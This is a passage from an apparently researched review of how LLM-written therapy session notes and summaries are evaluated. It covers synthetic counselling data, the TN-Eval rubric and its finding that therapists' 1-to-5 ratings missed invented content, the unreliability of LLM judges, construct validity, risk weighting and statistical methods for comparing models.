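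The synthetic counsellors also used a narrower range of strategies. No strategy accounted for more than 24% of supporters' messages in ESConv, while questions and suggestions together made up 94% of counsellors' messages in PsychEval. ESConv's supporters talked about themselves in 12% of their messages, but the synthetic counsellors almost never did. This difference is partly because professional counsellors, unlike peer supporters, are supposed to avoid talking about themselves.

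The most persistent difference was in how the client responded to the counsellor. Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's message helps to predict the client's next level of distress when the current level is already known:

I(counsellor's message; next distress | current distress).

The result is 0 if the message doesn't help at all. They also adjusted for the stage of the conversation, since a client and a counsellor who both follow a script will seem to respond to each other. For the counsellor's strategy, the result was 0.039 bits in ESConv and 0.007 in conversations written by GPT-4o. For the counsellor's emotion, it was 0.019 and 0.001. The values are small even for real people, but all eight synthetic datasets scored significantly lower than ESConv on emotion, and six did on strategy.

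More detailed instructions only partly solved the problem. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o how recovery should unfold, clients began to feel better 38% of the way through the conversation, up from 26% and closer to ESConv's 56%. Telling it to make the client respond to the counsellor raised the strategy figure only from 0.007 to 0.013. Three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on these measures of response.

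ESConv is an imperfect standard because it contains short text chats with crowd workers instead of professional counsellors, so some of the differences may come from comparing peer support with therapy. Gong and colleagues also didn't test any summaries. But their results suggest two ways synthetic sessions could make a summarisation test too easy. First, a model that always wrote "client felt better by the end" would be correct for 84% of SimPsyDial conversations but only 67% of ESConv ones. Second, a therapist's note should record which intervention helped and which one the client resisted. This is difficult to test with simulated clients whose distress hardly depends on what the counsellor says.

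## How therapists judge AI-written therapy notes

The clinicians who rated the MentalCLOUDS summaries did not rate any notes by therapists, so their scores can't show how the models compare with therapists. In *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), therapists judged notes by models and by therapists for the same conversations. They rated the models' notes as more faithful on a 1-to-5 scale, but when they checked the same notes sentence by sentence, the therapists' notes were clearly more faithful. The difference matters in practice because psychologists already use AI to draft progress notes (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*).

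### A rubric for a four-part note

The study used the SOAP note, a common format in medicine and therapy. SOAP stands for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. Shah and colleagues made a rubric for each part, a list of specific items that a rater checks one by one.

| Part | What it records | Mandatory items |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the client and family report | Main complaint, symptoms, history |
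| Objective | What the therapist observes | Behaviour, mental status |
| Assessment | How the therapist interprets this | Diagnosis or symptoms |
| Plan | What happens next | Future interventions, follow-up |

The rubric also has recommended items, such as direct quotations from the client, the techniques used in the session and the client's response to them. Another mandatory item applies to the whole note, which must show that the therapist assessed any safety concerns, such as suicide risk.

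A co-author with more than 20 years of experience as a therapist drafted the rubric with the researchers in three one-hour sessions. Four other therapists then judged whether each item was in the right part of the note and how important it was. All five agreed on where every item belonged, and their ratings of importance had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. Their lists might have differed more if each therapist had written one separately, because approving a finished list is easier than writing one.

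### Two ways of rating the same notes

The notes cover 50 conversations from AnnoMI, the collection of motivational interviewing videos mentioned earlier. The median conversation has 1,067 words, or about seven minutes of speech, which is much shorter than a normal session. Thirteen therapists wrote the human notes, at a cost of $206 each. Therapists rated AI notes from Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2, both from 2024 and now superseded. Both models received a simple prompt that described the four parts.

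Nine other therapists rated the notes, with two independent ratings for each. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for completeness, conciseness, faithfulness and overall acceptability. They also followed a more detailed procedure:

- For completeness, they read each part of the note and marked which rubric items it covered.
- For conciseness, they matched each sentence to a rubric item or marked it as unnecessary.
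- For faithfulness, they looked for the passage in the transcript that supported each sentence. If there was none, they recorded whether the sentence misinterpreted something or came "out of nowhere".

| | Therapists | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Rubric items covered | 29.5% | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| Conciseness, 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.83 | 4.88 |
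| Necessary sentences | 75.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Faithfulness, 1 to 5 | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.90 |
| Faithful sentences | 87.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Overall acceptability, 1 to 5 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 3.73 |

The models' notes were more complete and more concise than the therapists' by both methods, and the results conflict only on faithfulness. The therapists' lead of 15 to 19 percentage points in the sentence check is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than five times the standard error. Llama's lead of 0.25 on the faithfulness rating is less certain, at a little under two standard errors, but Mistral's lead of 0.47 is almost four standard errors.

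### How the order reversed

A rater who gives one score for faithfulness can rely on a general impression without finding evidence for each sentence, so a plausible invention can easily pass. In the sentence check, the rater can't rely on that impression because they have to point to a passage in the transcript.

One of the conversations is with a man whose wife wants him to stop smoking. In the therapist's short plan, the client will ask whether his wife can come to the next session and will try to smoke less. Llama's plan lists short-term and long-term goals, including a gradual plan for quitting, less anger and a better relationship with his wife and children. These goals sound right because they would suit almost any client in his position, but a rater who has to find where he and the therapist agreed on them may find nothing.

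The results for each part of the note support this explanation.

| | Faithful sentences: therapists | Llama | Mistral | Rating: therapists | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% | 4.64 | 4.66 | 4.87 |
| Objective | 85.1% | 49.0% | 60.4% | 4.40 | 4.75 | 4.94 |
| Assessment | 85.4% | 80.9% | 84.8% | 4.57 | 4.70 | 4.90 |
| Plan | 78.2% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.88 |

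More than half of the sentences in Mistral's plans failed the check, yet raters gave those plans 4.88 out of 5 for faithfulness. The models recorded what the client said well, slightly better than the therapists did. Nearly all of the models' deficit came from the objective section and the plan.

The prompt probably contributed to this. It told the models to note the client's "appearance, behavior, mood, affect, and speech patterns", although a written transcript contains little information about appearance. It also asked for both short-term and long-term goals, whether or not anyone had discussed them. A model that followed these instructions would often have had to invent something. Letting the models write "not discussed" might have helped, but Shah and colleagues used only one prompt and acknowledge that a better one could improve the results.

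The researchers suggest that the models' fluent English led raters to confuse good writing with accuracy. Length may also have affected the ratings, since the therapists' plans averaged 29 words and the two models' plans about 75. The therapist who helped write the rubric said therapists spend so much time on paperwork that they struggle to write descriptive notes.

Another, more favourable explanation for the models' high ratings is that many of the failed sentences could be harmless. The sentence check, like other fractions, doesn't measure how serious an error is. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) makes a related objection to checks of medical SOAP notes, arguing that flagging every claim the transcript doesn't state treats valid clinical inference as invention and greatly overstates hallucination.

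This objection doesn't explain the reversal well. Inference belongs mainly in the assessment, where the models were only 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points behind the therapists. The objection may apply more to the objective part, where a model could reasonably infer from the client's words that he was defensive. But the therapists' notes went through the same check, and 85% of their sentences in that part passed.

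### What the completeness score counts

Raters judged completeness from the note alone, without having to consult the transcript. This saved time, but it means that an invented statement could count as covering an item. The models' largest leads were on items in the two parts where they invented most:

| Item covered | Therapists | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour (objective) | 53% | 96% | 98% |
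| Mental status (objective) | 22% | 73% | 88% |
| Future interventions (plan) | 39% | 83% | 75% |
| Techniques used (objective) | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Response to the techniques (assessment) | 39% | 30% | 32% |
| Client's readiness to change (assessment) | 41% | 31% | 34% |

Some of the sentences that made the models' notes look more complete therefore probably also made them less faithful. A stricter score that counted an item only if a supported sentence covered it could considerably narrow the models' lead of about ten points.

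The therapists did better on items about the therapy itself. The clinicians in the MentalCLOUDS study complained that models failed to name the techniques used, and the larger models here showed the same weakness with different raters. Even the therapists rarely named the techniques, perhaps because every conversation was a demonstration of motivational interviewing.

The therapists' score of 29.5% partly reflects items that hardly ever apply to a seven-minute demonstration, so it doesn't mean they left out 70% of what mattered. For example, no group's notes covered homework from an earlier session more than 3% of the time, or a change of medication or treatment more than 9%.

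A more serious gap in the score is that it leaves out the mandatory item on safety. The published results list 23 other items, and averaging these gives exactly the overall scores reported for the therapists and Mistral. (For Llama, the average is 39.1%, so the published 39.7% may be a misprint.) A note could therefore omit a suicide risk without losing any points for completeness, although this was the most serious omission that clinicians found in the MentalCLOUDS summaries.

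### Agreement, and what the raters knew

The detailed procedure also made the two raters of each note agree more. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| | 1-to-5 rating | Rubric or sentence check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Conciseness | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Overall acceptability | 0.15 | – |

Two therapists rating the same text for completeness typically differed by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale, so a single rating is almost useless. The alphas for conciseness and faithfulness are low partly because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. When scores vary this little, alpha can be low even if the raters' scores are close.

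The higher alphas are still below 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. They show that the sentence check is easier to repeat, but they don't prove that it is right. The better reason to trust it on faithfulness is that each judgement comes with a passage that someone else can look up.

The only evidence that the therapists preferred the models' notes overall is their ratings, which showed little agreement between therapists (alpha of 0.15). Random disagreement would largely average out over 50 notes, and gaps of 1.0 and 1.4 points are too large to attribute to chance. But if the acceptability ratings have the same weakness as the faithfulness ratings, the therapists may have accepted notes without noticing their errors.

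The paper also contradicts itself on whether raters knew who had written each note. Its abstract describes "a blind test", and a later passage says that the experts weren't told the source of the notes, but another says that "the sources are revealed to the annotators". That passage could be missing a "not", or "sources" could mean the transcripts. The appendix doesn't settle the question. Even blind raters might have recognised the models' notes by their longer plans and similar phrasing, so the preference is hard to interpret without knowing what the raters saw.

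### Automatic checks that missed the difference

Each human evaluation cost $190, and the whole study cost $38,800. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to replace the therapists with programs. A judge model gave yes-or-no answers on whether a note covered each rubric item and whether each of its sentences fitted an item. AlignScore, the entailment metric described earlier, measured faithfulness. They also asked three judge models for ordinary 1-to-5 ratings.

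| Faithfulness according to | Therapists' notes | Llama's | Mistral's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists checking sentences | 87.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| AlignScore | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.49 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.91 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2, 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 4.95 | 4.99 |

Like the human raters using this scale, all three judge models mistakenly scored the therapists' notes lowest. Their ratings of individual notes correlated negatively with the sentence check, at −0.15 to −0.22. AlignScore did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.34, but reduced the therapists' lead over Llama to a few points and ranked Mistral first. A developer relying on any of these programs would have missed the most important problem with the models' notes.

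The automatic results for completeness were more useful. The judge models' answers on rubric items correlated with the therapists' at 0.44 to 0.58, and all three judges found that the therapists' notes covered less than the notes written by either model. The percentages varied by judge, though, with the therapists' notes covering 26% of the items according to Claude and 15% according to Mistral.

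The rubric also helped the judges less than the paper suggests. It improved their agreement with the therapists on conciseness in every case. On completeness, Claude's agreement was higher with the rubric (0.58) than with a 1-to-5 rating (0.46), but Llama and Mistral both did better with the 1-to-5 rating (0.55 each).

ROUGE and BERTScore did not distinguish between the models. Six general models scored between 39.4 and 41.1 on ROUGE-1 and between 87.6 and 88.1 on BERTScore, with the therapists' notes as references. Notes in this format share headings and stock phrases such as "client reports", which probably account for much of the overlap.

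*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports similar evidence from a mental health chatbot's replies. An ordinary LLM judge was right 54% of the time about whether a reply contained hallucinations, roughly what guessing would achieve on an evenly balanced sample. Smaller classifiers trained on annotated replies did much better, but they were worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. The exact figures may not apply to session notes, which are a different kind of text from replies to a client.

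### Models adapted to medicine or mental health

Shah and colleagues also generated notes with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, and a 13-billion-parameter version of MentalLlama. With Claude as the judge, these notes covered about 25% of the rubric items, fewer than the therapists' notes (26%) and far fewer than those from the six general models (35% to 38%). MentalLlama had led on ROUGE in the MentalCLOUDS study, but training on specialist text evidently doesn't guarantee a fuller note.

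The two adapted models had the highest AlignScores, at about 80, compared with 69 to 76 for the general ones. Their notes may have contained fewer invented details because they covered less, like GPT-4o's summaries in the contract comparison. But no therapist rated the adapted models' notes, and AlignScore was only weakly related to the therapists' judgements of faithfulness, so it is uncertain whether these notes were more faithful.

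### What belongs in a therapy note

A SOAP rubric can only assess what the format covers. *Towards Richer AI-Assisted Psychotherapy Note-Making and Performance Benchmarking* (2025) argues that the format is too superficial and neglects the client's history, mental status and the process of therapy. The researchers worked with mental health professionals to develop an alternative called iCARE, which has 17 aspects in five groups: identifying details, main concerns and history, assessment, risk and crisis, and engagement and next steps. Because risk has a separate group, a benchmark that scores each aspect could show a missed suicide risk that the completeness score in *TN-Eval* would hide.

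The researchers built PATH, a dataset of annotated sessions, around these aspects and tested 11 models on it, using automatic metrics and human ratings. Gemini Pro got the best human ratings, and GPT-4o-mini also did well on several aspects. All the models had trouble with the order of events and with complex interpretations of the therapy. Getting the order wrong can change the meaning of a note. For example, if a client's panic attacks began after she stopped her medication, a note that reverses the two events could lead a reader to think the medication had failed.

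Professions may also want different things from a note. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small study of an AI tool's notes, psychologists rated them lower for succinctness than physicians did. The researchers suggest that psychologists care more about social context and narrative detail, which short notes tend to lose.

### Whether a summary shows how the therapist behaved

A supervisor may need to know from a summary whether the therapist listened, or simply told the client what to do. Kumar, Rajawat and Ntoutsi (2025), in *Mitigating Semantic Drift*, tested whether summaries preserve such qualities. Experts rated all 131 AnnoMI sessions from 1 to 5 on six of them:

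- evocation, or drawing out the client's own reasons to change
- collaboration
- respect for the client's autonomy
- direction
- empathy
- a non-judgmental attitude

The resulting dataset is called AnnoSUM-MI. For 34 of the sessions, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each wrote summaries using two prompts. Each model then rated all six sets of summaries on the same qualities, which made 18 experiments. If a summary preserves a quality, its rating should be close to the experts' rating of the original session.

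ChatGPT's ratings of its own summaries came closest to the experts' ratings, within one point. Gemini's summaries deviated most, and Kumar and colleagues describe them as brief and extreme. A one-point margin is generous on this scale, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within a point of every rating except 1 and 5. The researchers also acknowledge that it is a problem for ChatGPT to judge its own work, which is how it got its best result. The experts' ratings are an uncertain standard too, because their agreement on 15 sessions was only moderate (the paper gives Cohen's kappa as both 0.50 and 0.52).

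In one of the printed examples, a patient with a sore throat worries about losing his job, and the doctor accuses him of "a little bit of grand staging". ChatGPT's summary describes the doctor as lacking empathy and collaboration, and the other two models' summaries also address the six qualities by name. These summaries are closer to reviews of the doctor than to records of the session, so a model that rates them can find the answer in the text instead of inferring it from what happened.

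The models' reviews don't fully agree with one another either. According to Gemini's review, the doctor gives no clear direction, while according to DeepSeek's, he directs the conversation towards a diagnosis and treatment.

The instruction to the judge is ambiguous too. The judge has to score empathy, but the score is also supposed to show how well the summary captures the conversation. An accurate summary of a cold, dismissive session should get a 1 if the score measures empathy and a 5 if it measures accuracy. Some of the measured deviation could therefore come from the instruction rather than the summaries. These results can't show which model best preserves the qualities of a session.

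### Months of posts instead of one session

Clinicians may also want to follow a person's mood between sessions. *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring* (Klein, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model summaries of timelines of posts on TalkLife, a peer support platform. The timelines in the paper's collection contain 12 to 124 posts each. Each summary had to describe the person's mental state, how they tended to relate to themselves and others, and changes over time.

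The researchers used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model they could run without sending private posts to an outside company. In the simplest version, Llama summarised the whole timeline from one prompt. In the two staged versions, it first marked clinically relevant phrases. Either Llama or a separate compression network then wrote a short summary based on those phrases, and Llama turned the summary into a clinical account.

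Three graduate students in clinical psychology wrote the human summaries. They also served as the raters, each judging the three model summaries and one by another student for every timeline, without knowing who had written which. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5 for 30 timelines:

| | Students | Staged, with compression network | Staged, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
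| General usefulness | 3.63 | 3.28 | 3.38 |

The students' lead on factual consistency is statistically significant, but their lead on usefulness isn't (P = 0.07 and 0.11). The abstract says that the version with the compression network also beat the Llama-only version on usefulness, but by its own figures the difference between those two versions was not significant on either measure.

These raters noticed that the models' summaries were less faithful even though they used a 1-to-5 scale, so such ratings don't always hide errors. The students had read the whole timeline just before rating, and Llama 2's errors may have been easier to spot than those of the newer models in *TN-Eval*. The students had also trained together, so they may have shared an idea of a good summary that favoured their own group's work.

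Working in stages helped most with changes over time. The single-prompt version's average rating on this was more than three standard deviations below the others, while the staged versions roughly matched the students. Trouble with the order of events may therefore depend partly on how a developer sets up the task.

Two clinicians who had not written any of the summaries compared the students' and models' summaries for four of the timelines. They found the models' summaries fuller but more generic. One student's summary linked a person's wish for closeness to an earlier hurt, then to anger at the other person, and then to self-harm and despair. The model's summary described the same relationship in general terms. But the models' summaries also included clinically relevant points that the students had missed, such as one person's aggressive way of communicating.

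Klein and colleagues tried to measure how generic the summaries were by calculating ROUGE between summaries of different people. A high score means a writer uses many of the same words to describe different people. The average ROUGE-1 was 0.28 for the students and 0.47 to 0.48 for the staged versions. This fits the clinicians' impression, but varied wording alone doesn't show that a summary is good. The single-prompt version scored 0.36, so its wording was more varied than that of the staged versions, but raters found it much less useful.

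### Notes written for the client

In *CogNote*, Chen, Chen and Shen (2026) propose notes that help clients remember what they worked out in cognitive behavioural therapy. A list of symptoms is of little use to a client who reads the notes after a session. In one example, a student believes he is inferior because his classmates answer questions faster. The note, written in the first person, records the situation, his feelings and his original thought. It then gives the evidence for and against that thought, the thought that replaced it and some brief advice.

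The C-TIND dataset has 1,800 conversations, 450 for each of four techniques for questioning a negative thought. GPT-4o wrote both the counsellor's and the client's side of the conversations, as well as the reference notes, which average 158 words. Counsellors reviewed samples of the conversations, and three evaluators gave 80 of the reference notes an average score of 4.69 out of 5.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these notes and called the result CogNote. They tested it on 400 conversations, and three evaluators rated a sample of 50.

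| | ROUGE-1 | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not told the technique | 55.7 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, told the technique and given an example | 62.8 | 3.92 |
| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned on C-TIND | 71.1 | 4.33 |
| CogNote | 71.3 | 4.36 |

Evaluators preferred CogNote to the two prompted versions in 98% and 95% of comparisons. Its lead over the fine-tuned Vicuna was not significant, so the training notes seem to matter more than which of these models is trained on them. ROUGE and the human ratings rank the models in the same order here. This may be partly because every reference note follows a fixed layout, and a fine-tuned model learns both that layout and GPT-4o's phrasing. Raters could see some of the resulting differences, since a prompted model sometimes switched to the third person or added an irrelevant opening sentence.

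The benchmark's conversations follow a fixed course from a negative thought to a better one. They leave out the hardest cases, in which real clients reject the new thought or leave the session undecided. A model that has learned this fixed pattern might record progress the client never made. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic conversations lack the hesitation and digressions of real ones, and that the study can't show clinical benefit. The obvious next test would be to give clients the notes and ask them a week later what they remembered and used.

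### No test yet of the newest models

No published study appears to have tested therapy notes written by a model released in the second half of 2026. *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a review from August 2026, still discusses older models in its section on session summaries. Newer models might invent fewer plans and observations, but the *TN-Eval* results are a reason not to infer this from high ratings.

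Repeating that study with a current model would be fairly cheap because Shah and colleagues are sharing the rubric and the therapists' annotations. At $190 per evaluation, rating 50 new notes would cost $9,500. But the AnnoMI conversations have been public for years, so a new model may have seen them in training. Adding a few unpublished sessions, with the clients' consent, would help show whether that affected the ratings.

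## From a benchmark score to a decision about one use

Suppose a benchmark of counselling summaries gives model A an average score of 0.78 and model B 0.75, and a clinic has to choose between them. The step from "A scores higher" to "A is better for this clinic" depends on five assumptions:

- The benchmark's sessions resemble the clinic's in length, language and type of client.
- The models did the same task in the benchmark as they would do in the clinic, such as writing a four-part note.
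- The score gives each kind of error about as much weight as the clinic would.
- The metric measures the quality it claims to measure.
- The difference between A and B is larger than chance would produce.

If any of these assumptions is false, B could be the better choice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each, and then limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A clinic that doesn't know whether the first two assumptions hold could conclude only that A did better on the sessions in the benchmark.

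### Construct validity

A construct is something people can't measure directly, such as depression or skill at summarising. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is good evidence about the construct. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s, and Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues apply it to language models in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025).

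One example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. Researchers compared people's scores with diagnoses from another established assessment, to see whether the questionnaire identified the same people. They also compared its questions with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two partly, but left out agitation. The completeness score in *TN-Eval* similarly leaves out the item on safety.

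*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). ROUGE and the clinicians ranked the three MentalCLOUDS finalists differently, which is a sign of poor convergent validity. If the therapists in *TN-Eval* gave high marks for faithfulness partly because a note was well written, their ratings had poor discriminant validity.

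Many benchmark papers don't discuss validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

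Bean and colleagues also show how convenient test material can mislead. Some maths benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. Training videos of therapy may have the same problem, because their makers want to show a technique clearly.

### An exam score that did not carry over

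Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, with real patient records. For each question, they found ten hospital notes in which the physician's assessment and plan contained the correct answer, which was a drug or diagnosis. They then tested whether models could reach the right decision in those cases. They also measured each model's accuracy on the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly.

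| | MedQA | Patient records | Patient records, after a correct MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

A hospital could learn almost nothing from the exam results about which model would do best on its records. Of the 21 pairs of models, nine ranked in the same order on both tests, eleven ranked in the opposite order, and one tied. GPT-4 dropped on the patient records partly because it often gave no answer, but excluding it still leaves seven pairs in the same order and seven in the opposite order.

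These seven models are a small sample, and all are now obsolete. Two cases with the same correct answer may also differ greatly in difficulty. Still, the experiment is a useful pattern for summarisation. An evaluator could rank several models on a public benchmark, rank them again on a clinic's own sessions, and check whether the order stays the same.

### How much each error matters

Suppose model A keeps 90% of a session's general content but only 80% of the statements about risk, such as suicidal thoughts. Model B keeps 80% of the general content and 95% of the risk statements. A combined score multiplies each share by a weight and adds the results:

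score = general weight × general share + risk weight × risk share.

| General weight | Risk weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.88** | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 | **0.92** |

The summaries are the same in every row, but A scores higher when risk has less than 40% of the weight and B scores higher when it has more. Counting every fact equally also gives risk a weight, even if nobody chose it. If a typical session contains 38 general facts and two about risk, risk gets 5% of the weight and A scores 0.90 to B's 0.81.

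A weighted average also lets good coverage of ordinary content make up for missed risks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averages that hide a serious weakness in this way. A clinic could instead reject any model that keeps less than 90% of risk statements, then compare the remaining models on general content. This minimum rules out A whatever the weights. B would pass but still loses one risk statement in 20, so the clinic might reject both.

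### Whether the difference is larger than chance

A different sample of sessions would have given A and B slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much the difference between them could vary. If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the interval from paired differences. For each session, subtract B's score from A's to get a difference dᵢ. If d̄ is the average difference over n sessions, then

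standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

95% interval = d̄ ± 1.96 × standard error.

Pairing helps because some sessions, such as rambling ones, lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. Suppose A and B average 0.78 and 0.75 on 100 sessions, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. An interval for the difference that ignores the pairing runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so B could be just as good. The paired interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, so A's lead is probably real. With only 50 sessions, even the paired interval would just include zero.

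The formula assumes that the sessions are independent. Ten sessions with the same client are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten sessions with different clients. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with maths problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one sample to the next. When they were ten variants of each of ten templates, the figure was 9.2. The textbook correction multiplies the variance by

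1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are. If 100 sessions come from ten clients and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, and the sessions are worth about 36 independent ones. The true value of ρ could be quite different. Qiu found about 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

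A model's output also varies between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, the same model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Lowering the temperature would reduce this variation, but Miller advises against doing so just to get steadier scores, because it changes the model's behaviour. He suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each question instead.

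Small tests need a different kind of interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. For a single model's scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which avoid this problem.

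### When nobody has found an error

The clinicians in the MentalCLOUDS study found at least one missed suicide risk. Suppose a newer model misses none in 39 sessions that all contain a risk. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of 39 sessions without a miss is (1 − p)³⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. For n sessions, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for side effects in small medical trials. For 39 sessions without a miss, the bound is 7.4%, or about one missed risk in every 14 sessions. If the model had missed one risk, the bound would be 11.6%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 sessions without a miss. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of sessions without a miss, gives 7.7% for 39 sessions.

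The number of sessions needed grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same calculation for harmful outputs and finds that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

Only sessions that contain a risk count towards n. If five of the 39 sessions had contained one, the bound would be 45%. If one session in 20 contains a risk, a clinic would need almost 6,000 ordinary sessions to collect 299 that contain one. The clinic could select sessions with a risk, but would have to report them separately because they would distort the average for ordinary sessions.

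The bound also assumes that raters notice every missed risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If raters notice only 80% of missed risks, finding none in 39 sessions is compatible with a true rate as high as 9.2%. An LLM judge may overlook even more. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) therefore uses a small set of human-labelled examples to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and adjusts the pass mark to account for those errors.

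### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks can be used to rule out weak models cheaply. In the six-domain study, mT5 came last in every domain, so the news results alone would have been enough to reject it. Shah and colleagues paid $190 per evaluation. At that rate, having therapists rate 50 notes from each of the 39 models in *MÖVE* would cost about $370,000, while rating 50 notes from each of three finalists would cost $28,500.

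Screening often doesn't need the whole benchmark. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selected about 35% of the questions from 15 benchmarks and ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set did (an average τ of 0.93). *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses older models' results to choose the most informative questions for a new model. This method needed as few as a fifth of the questions that random selection needed for an equally narrow confidence interval. A single run of HELM, a large collection of tests, can cost $9,337, so using fewer questions can save considerable money.

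The other argument for benchmarks is that a model that does well on one usually does well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings. All 66 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, and their correlations averaged 0.79. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks, a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores.

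Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of that drop is very uncertain. A clinic usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and benchmark scores may agree less for those models.

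Models' scores on different tests are not always correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, not with professional work, and few of them test anything like summarising a therapy session. Among summarisation tests, model rankings on coverage carried over from news to other domains much better than rankings on faithfulness. The evidence therefore supports using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but gives much weaker support for choosing among the shortlisted models, especially where scores are saturated. Dropping only models that are far behind is also safer, because a poor metric can eliminate a good model.

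### Designing a local test

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* divides the work among three parties. The provider should supply evidence of what a model can do and where it fails, the organisation using the model should show that this evidence applies to its own work, and an assessor should check whether the evidence supports the intended use. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A clinic could do the same with two or three shortlisted models.

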